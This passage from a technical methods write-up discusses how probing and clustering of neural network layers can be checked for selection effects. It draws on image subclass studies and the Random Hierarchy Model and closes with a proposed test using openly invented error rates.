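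Running the full analysis on data with no signal can also expose mistakes in the standard errors. Hai and Li repeated their cross-validation with five different random divisions of the same sentences. When they ran the whole procedure on random noise and treated the five results as independent, a test at the 5% level gave false positives 22% to 37% of the time. Averaging the five results but using the standard error for a single result still gave 7% to 11%, because cross-validation makes the scores more variable. They therefore multiplied the standard error by 1.4, which lowered the rate to between 2% and 4% in all the settings they relied on.

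Beating shuffled labels only rules out chance. Jalal-Kamali gave the same 100 requests to Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had not written any of the responses, and trained probes on its vectors to predict what the large model would do. These probes reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72, presumably because some requests are more ambiguous than others and even a small model represents that. The relevant margin for the large model's probes is therefore about 14 points over the small model's, not 37 points over chance.

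## Checking a correction on data with known latent variables

Shuffled labels show how an analysis behaves when there is nothing to find. To check a correction for missing items, a researcher needs data with a known answer for every item, including those the filter removes. She can then compare the corrected error with the true error. Suitable data include photographs whose classes divide into known subclasses and artificial languages built from hidden symbols.

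### Image classes with known subclasses

In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith trained image classifiers using only broad class labels and tested whether clustering could recover finer classes. They used BREEDS, a part of ImageNet arranged so that classes share a parent only if they look somewhat alike. One of their three datasets has 17 broad classes of living things, such as bears and beetles, with four subclasses each. At each layer, they clustered held-out images within each broad class and compared the clusters with the subclasses. They also trained a linear probe to predict the subclass.

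The clustering scores rose less steadily with depth than probe accuracy did, and varied even between layers in the same block of the network. Clustering was best at the end of ResNet-50, but in VGG-16 it was best at the first of the three final fully connected layers. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, moved VGG-16's peak to an earlier layer without raising it. Vision transformers clustered worse than ResNet-50, but the only one with a reported accuracy was also less accurate on the broad classes of one dataset (81% against 92%), so architecture may not be the only reason.

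The clusters also matched the subclasses much better when Nguyen and Kornblith regrouped the subclasses at random, so that a broad class might contain both birds and furniture. They suggest that a network learns separate features for each subclass if the subclasses have little in common. Poor clusters can therefore reflect how similar the subclasses are, as well as how deep the layer is.

The scores need careful interpretation. One score, purity, is the share of images that belong to the most common subclass in their cluster. In VGG-16's second-to-last layer, the two best clustering methods had a purity of 0.36 to 0.38. Each broad class has 200 validation images, 50 from each of four ImageNet classes, and sorting them at random into four equal clusters would give a purity of about 0.31. Another method, single linkage, scored about 0.27, roughly what one cluster of 197 images and three single-image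 clusters would give. A minimum cluster size would then remove very few images, even though the clusters carry almost no information about the subclasses.

Purity can also be high because most clusters contain only one image, which makes them pure by definition. *HOLE* (2025) clustered images from ten classes at each layer of a vision transformer. Purity was high throughout, but the number of clusters fell from 199 to 33 in the last layers. The paper's figures imply a sample of about 200 images, so nearly every image was its own cluster in the earlier layers. With 200 images, requiring at least two per cluster would keep 1% of the images when there are 199 clusters and at least 84% when there are 33.

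Nguyen and Kornblith's most important result for a correction is that three training runs of the same network gave nearly identical curves of clustering score against depth, but the clusters themselves agreed poorly at most layers. The main exception was the last few layers of networks trained on the randomly regrouped classes. A filter based on cluster membership could therefore keep different images in each run, even if the curves looked the same.

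There appears to be no direct replication of this study. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) had used a similar design in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merging the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 image dataset into five for training. The last-layer vectors seemed to collapse to one point per merged class, but clustering the small remaining variation recovered the original ten classes. A theoretical result suggests that this would work less well for rarer subclasses. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) proves, for a simplified network, that training on broad labels leaves subclass features almost undetectable because these features occur less often than the ones subclasses share.

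*LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) applied probes and k-means to every layer of seven video and multimodal models. On a dataset of human actions, the two methods usually worked best in the same part of the network. Both did best at the first video layer in two models and at the final layer in another. This agreement differs from the mismatch in Nguyen and Kornblith's networks, but the study did not train networks on broad labels and then look for subclasses.

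None of these studies measured a selection effect. Nguyen and Kornblith's clustering method assigns every image to a cluster, and their subclasses are about equally common. To test a correction on their data, a researcher could make some subclasses rare, for instance by training on 1,300, 325, 144 and 81 images of the four subclasses in each broad class. The researcher could then apply a cluster-size filter and use the known labels to measure the error on the images it removed.

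### An artificial language with hidden symbols

Nobody can calculate in advance how much data a network needs to learn a particular subclass of photographs. This calculation is possible for artificial data from the Random Hierarchy Model, which Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. The model generates strings of visible symbols from several levels of hidden ones.

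Each level has its own vocabulary of v symbols. A rule replaces one symbol with a sequence of s symbols from the level below. Every symbol has m rules, drawn at random when the researcher creates the grammar. For example, a hidden symbol "a" might become either 000 or 101. These two sequences are synonyms, because swapping them doesn't change any symbol at a higher level. No two symbols share a sequence, so each valid sequence has exactly one parent symbol.

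A program generates a string by drawing a symbol at the top level and replacing it using one of that symbol's rules. It then replaces each resulting symbol in the same way, for L rounds in total. With v = 16, m = 4, s = 2 and L = 4, each string has 16 visible symbols. It also has eight hidden symbols at level 1, four at level 2, two at level 3 and one at the top. The program can record every hidden symbol, so a researcher has the correct label for every item.

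A network that sees only the visible symbols can identify synonyms by their context. The rest of the string depends on a pair's parent, not on which of the parent's rules produced the pair, so synonyms occur in the same contexts. The signal gets weaker with distance, and each unknown rule between the pair and the symbol that the network is predicting multiplies the amount of data needed by about m.

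Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, compare two ways of training. If a network predicts visible symbols, learning the hidden symbols at level ℓ takes about

v × m^(ℓ+2)

strings, because higher levels are further from the visible symbols. If it instead predicts hidden symbols that it has already worked out, the distance stays the same, and every level takes about v × m³. For v = 16 and m = 4, this gives:

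| Level of the hidden symbols | Strings needed when predicting visible symbols | Strings needed when predicting hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4,100 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 16,400 | 1,000 |

These are orders of magnitude, since the formulas omit constant and logarithmic factors. Korchinski and colleagues proved the m³ result for a clustering algorithm, assuming that the hidden symbols' contexts are different enough to tell apart. They also tested data2vec, a method that trains a network to predict its own internal vectors for masked parts of the input. With 16 symbols and four levels, the number of strings it needed grew as m to the power 2.8, close to the predicted 3. When they trained the same network to predict masked visible symbols instead, the number followed the predicted m⁵ growth.

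### Why rare pairs are noisier

For each occurrence of a pair, the clustering algorithm records which symbol appears at a nearby position, as a vector with a 1 for that symbol and 0 for all others. It averages these vectors to estimate the pair's context. Averaging N independent observations divides their variance by N. The variance of one observation is at most 1, so the typical error of the estimate is at most 1/√N.

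This also explains the m³ factor. The true averages for different hidden symbols are about 1/m apart, and reducing the error to roughly that size takes about m² occurrences of each pair. There are v × m valid pairs, all about equally common, so we need about v × m³ strings to see each pair m² times at a given position. With v = 16 and m = 4, that means 16 occurrences of each of 64 pairs, or 1,024 strings.

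Suppose that one pair occurs 400 times and another 16 times. The typical error is up to 0.05 for the first pair and up to 0.25 for the second. Hidden symbols are only about 0.25 apart, so the algorithm can easily put the rare pair in the wrong cluster. If the researcher keeps only pairs with at least 100 occurrences, she removes the rare pair, and the remaining clusters look cleaner only because the threshold has selected for frequency.

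The standard Random Hierarchy Model is unsuitable for studying this selection because its pairs are almost equally common. A count threshold would remove nearly all of them or nearly none. In their 2023 paper, Cagnetta and colleagues suggested unequal frequencies as an extension, and Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) developed it in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*. At one level of the hierarchy, they gave a symbol's k-th most common rule a probability proportional to

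k^−(1+a)

where a larger a makes the frequencies more unequal. The rules at the other levels stayed equally common.

For a network that learns to classify strings by their top symbol, the number of labelled strings needed to learn a level-1 rule with probability f is about v × m^(L−1) / f. For the same 16-symbol, four-level language with a = 1, this gives:

| Rule for a level-1 symbol | Probability | Labelled strings needed |
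|---|---|---|
| Most common | 70.2% | 1,500 |
| Second | 17.6% | 5,800 |
| Third | 7.8% | 13,100 |
| Rarest | 4.4% | 23,300 |

If all four rules were equally common, each would take about 4,100. The learning curves of the convolutional networks in the 2025 paper closely matched the theory. The paper concludes that a network cannot deduce rare rules from frequent ones, so a network trained on too few strings may never learn the rare ones. In that case, a high probe error on rare pairs would reflect a real gap in what the network learned.

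The theory is less settled for networks that predict visible symbols. When the rules are equally common, the 2025 formula for predicting the last symbol of a string agrees with the 2026 formula at level 1, but at level 2 it implies v × m⁵ instead of v × m⁴. A researcher should therefore measure how much data each level takes rather than rely on either formula.

### Level in the hierarchy and depth in the network

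A hidden symbol's level in the hierarchy need not match the depth of the layer that represents it. For example, Korchinski and colleagues used an eight-layer network on a language with four levels.

The 2023 paper has a measure that keeps level and depth apart. The researcher replaces the sequences at level l with synonyms and measures how much the vectors at layer k change:

S(k, l) = average of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(x with synonyms exchanged)‖² / average of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(y)‖²

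where f_k(x) is the layer's activations for string x, and y is an unrelated string. A value near 0 means that the layer represents synonyms alike, and a value near 1 means that it separates them as much as unrelated strings. In a four-layer convolutional network, exchanging synonyms among the visible symbols made almost no difference from layer 2 onward. Exchanging synonyms one level up made almost no difference from layer 3 onward.

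In data2vec, too, clusters for each higher level first appeared one layer later, but the lower-level clusters persisted in deeper layers. The pattern is similar for photographs. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* reports that in ResNet152, probe accuracy on the broad division between animals and objects levelled off around layer 124, while accuracy on the 300 finer classes kept rising.

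Each error curve should show the probing error for a single level across all layers. If a researcher probed level 1 at an early layer and level 3 at a deep one, the error might rise simply because level 3 is harder to learn.

### A proposed check

Nobody appears to have tested corrections for this selection effect on the Random Hierarchy Model. One way to test them is to use the language above with unequal level-1 rules. The researcher trains a network, then generates 10,000 new strings as a fixed panel. An item is a pair of neighbouring visible symbols that share a parent, so the panel has 80,000 items. At each layer, a probe predicts the level-1 parent from the average of the pair's two vectors. The researcher trains the probes on other, unfiltered strings.

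To find the true error at each layer, she runs the same probes on a much larger set of new strings, perhaps a million. She then clusters the panel's vectors separately at each layer, keeps only clusters of at least 1,000 items, and calculates three curves:

- the naive curve, from the retained items alone;
- the weighted curve, which weights each retained item by the inverse of the retention rate for its rule's frequency;
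- the full-panel curve, from all 80,000 items.

The full-panel curve should match the true error except for sampling noise. The naive curve could be wrong in a predictable way. Suppose an early layer has a separate cluster for each distinct pair. A pair produced by its parent's most common rule occurs about 3,500 times in the panel, while pairs from the other three rules occur about 880, 390 and 220 times. Only pairs from the most common rule pass the filter, so the layer retains 70% of its items. If a deep layer groups synonyms, each of the 16 hidden symbols has a cluster of about 5,000 items, and every item passes.

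With invented error rates, the result might be:

| Rule that produced the pair | Error at the early layer | Error at the deep layer |
|---|---|---|
| Most common | 2% | 1% |
| Second | 10% | 3% |
| Third | 25% | 5% |
| Rarest | 50% | 10% |
| All items (true error) | 7.3% | 2.1% |
| Retained items (naive error) | 2.0% | 2.1% |

The true error falls by more than 5 points, but the naive curve is almost flat. Weighting does not help because the early layer has no items left from three of the four rules.

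To test weighting fairly, the researcher needs a filter that leaves some items of every kind. She could remove items at random, keeping 100%, 80%, 40% and 10% of those from the four rules, in order of frequency. She could then use a filter with the same retention rates that favours items that are easy for the probe. With the early layer's error rates, and assuming that the easier items retained from the three less common rules have errors of 5%, 10% and 20%, the three estimates would be:

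| Filter | Naive | Weighted | Full panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of at least 1,000 items | 2.0% | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| Random removal within each rule | 4.3% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Removal that favours easy items | 2.9% | 3.9% | 7.3% |

Random removal tests the calculation. If the weighted and full-panel results differ by more than chance, the code probably has a mistake. Once that test passes, the researcher can try cluster-size filters with lower thresholds or with a clustering algorithm that makes less tidy groups. If every rule still has some retained items, any remaining gap between the weighted and full-panel curves comes from selection among items with equally common rules.

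The check should also include a real loss of information. From some layer onward, the researcher could replace the recorded vectors of all pairs from the rarest rules with their average. A probe couldn't then tell these pairs apart, so it would be right about only one in 16. If the layer otherwise had the early layer's error rates, the true error would rise from 7.3% to 9.2%.

But the roughly 3,500 affected items would now have identical vectors and form one large cluster, which would pass the filter. The rare items would therefore re-enter the study at the layer where their information disappeared, and the naive error would rise from 2.0% to 7.4%, an increase almost three times the true one.

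The 80,000 items include only 64 distinct pairs, 16 for each rule frequency, so a few unusually easy pairs could strongly influence the result. Generating more strings from the same grammar would not solve this. The researcher should repeat the check with several random grammars, and train more than one network on each, since Nguyen and Kornblith found that clusters differ between runs.

A correction could still work on this language and fail on a natural one, where boundaries between phrases vary and the same words can have several readings. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) describes a harder version in which a symbol can produce either two or three symbols. With four levels, strings contain between 16 and 81 visible symbols, and the same short sequence can have different parents. The researcher still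 knows the correct parents from the program that generated the string, but even a perfect probe would sometimes get them wrong if the string is ambiguous. The researcher would then have to work out how much of the error is unavoidable before attributing the rest to the network or the probe.
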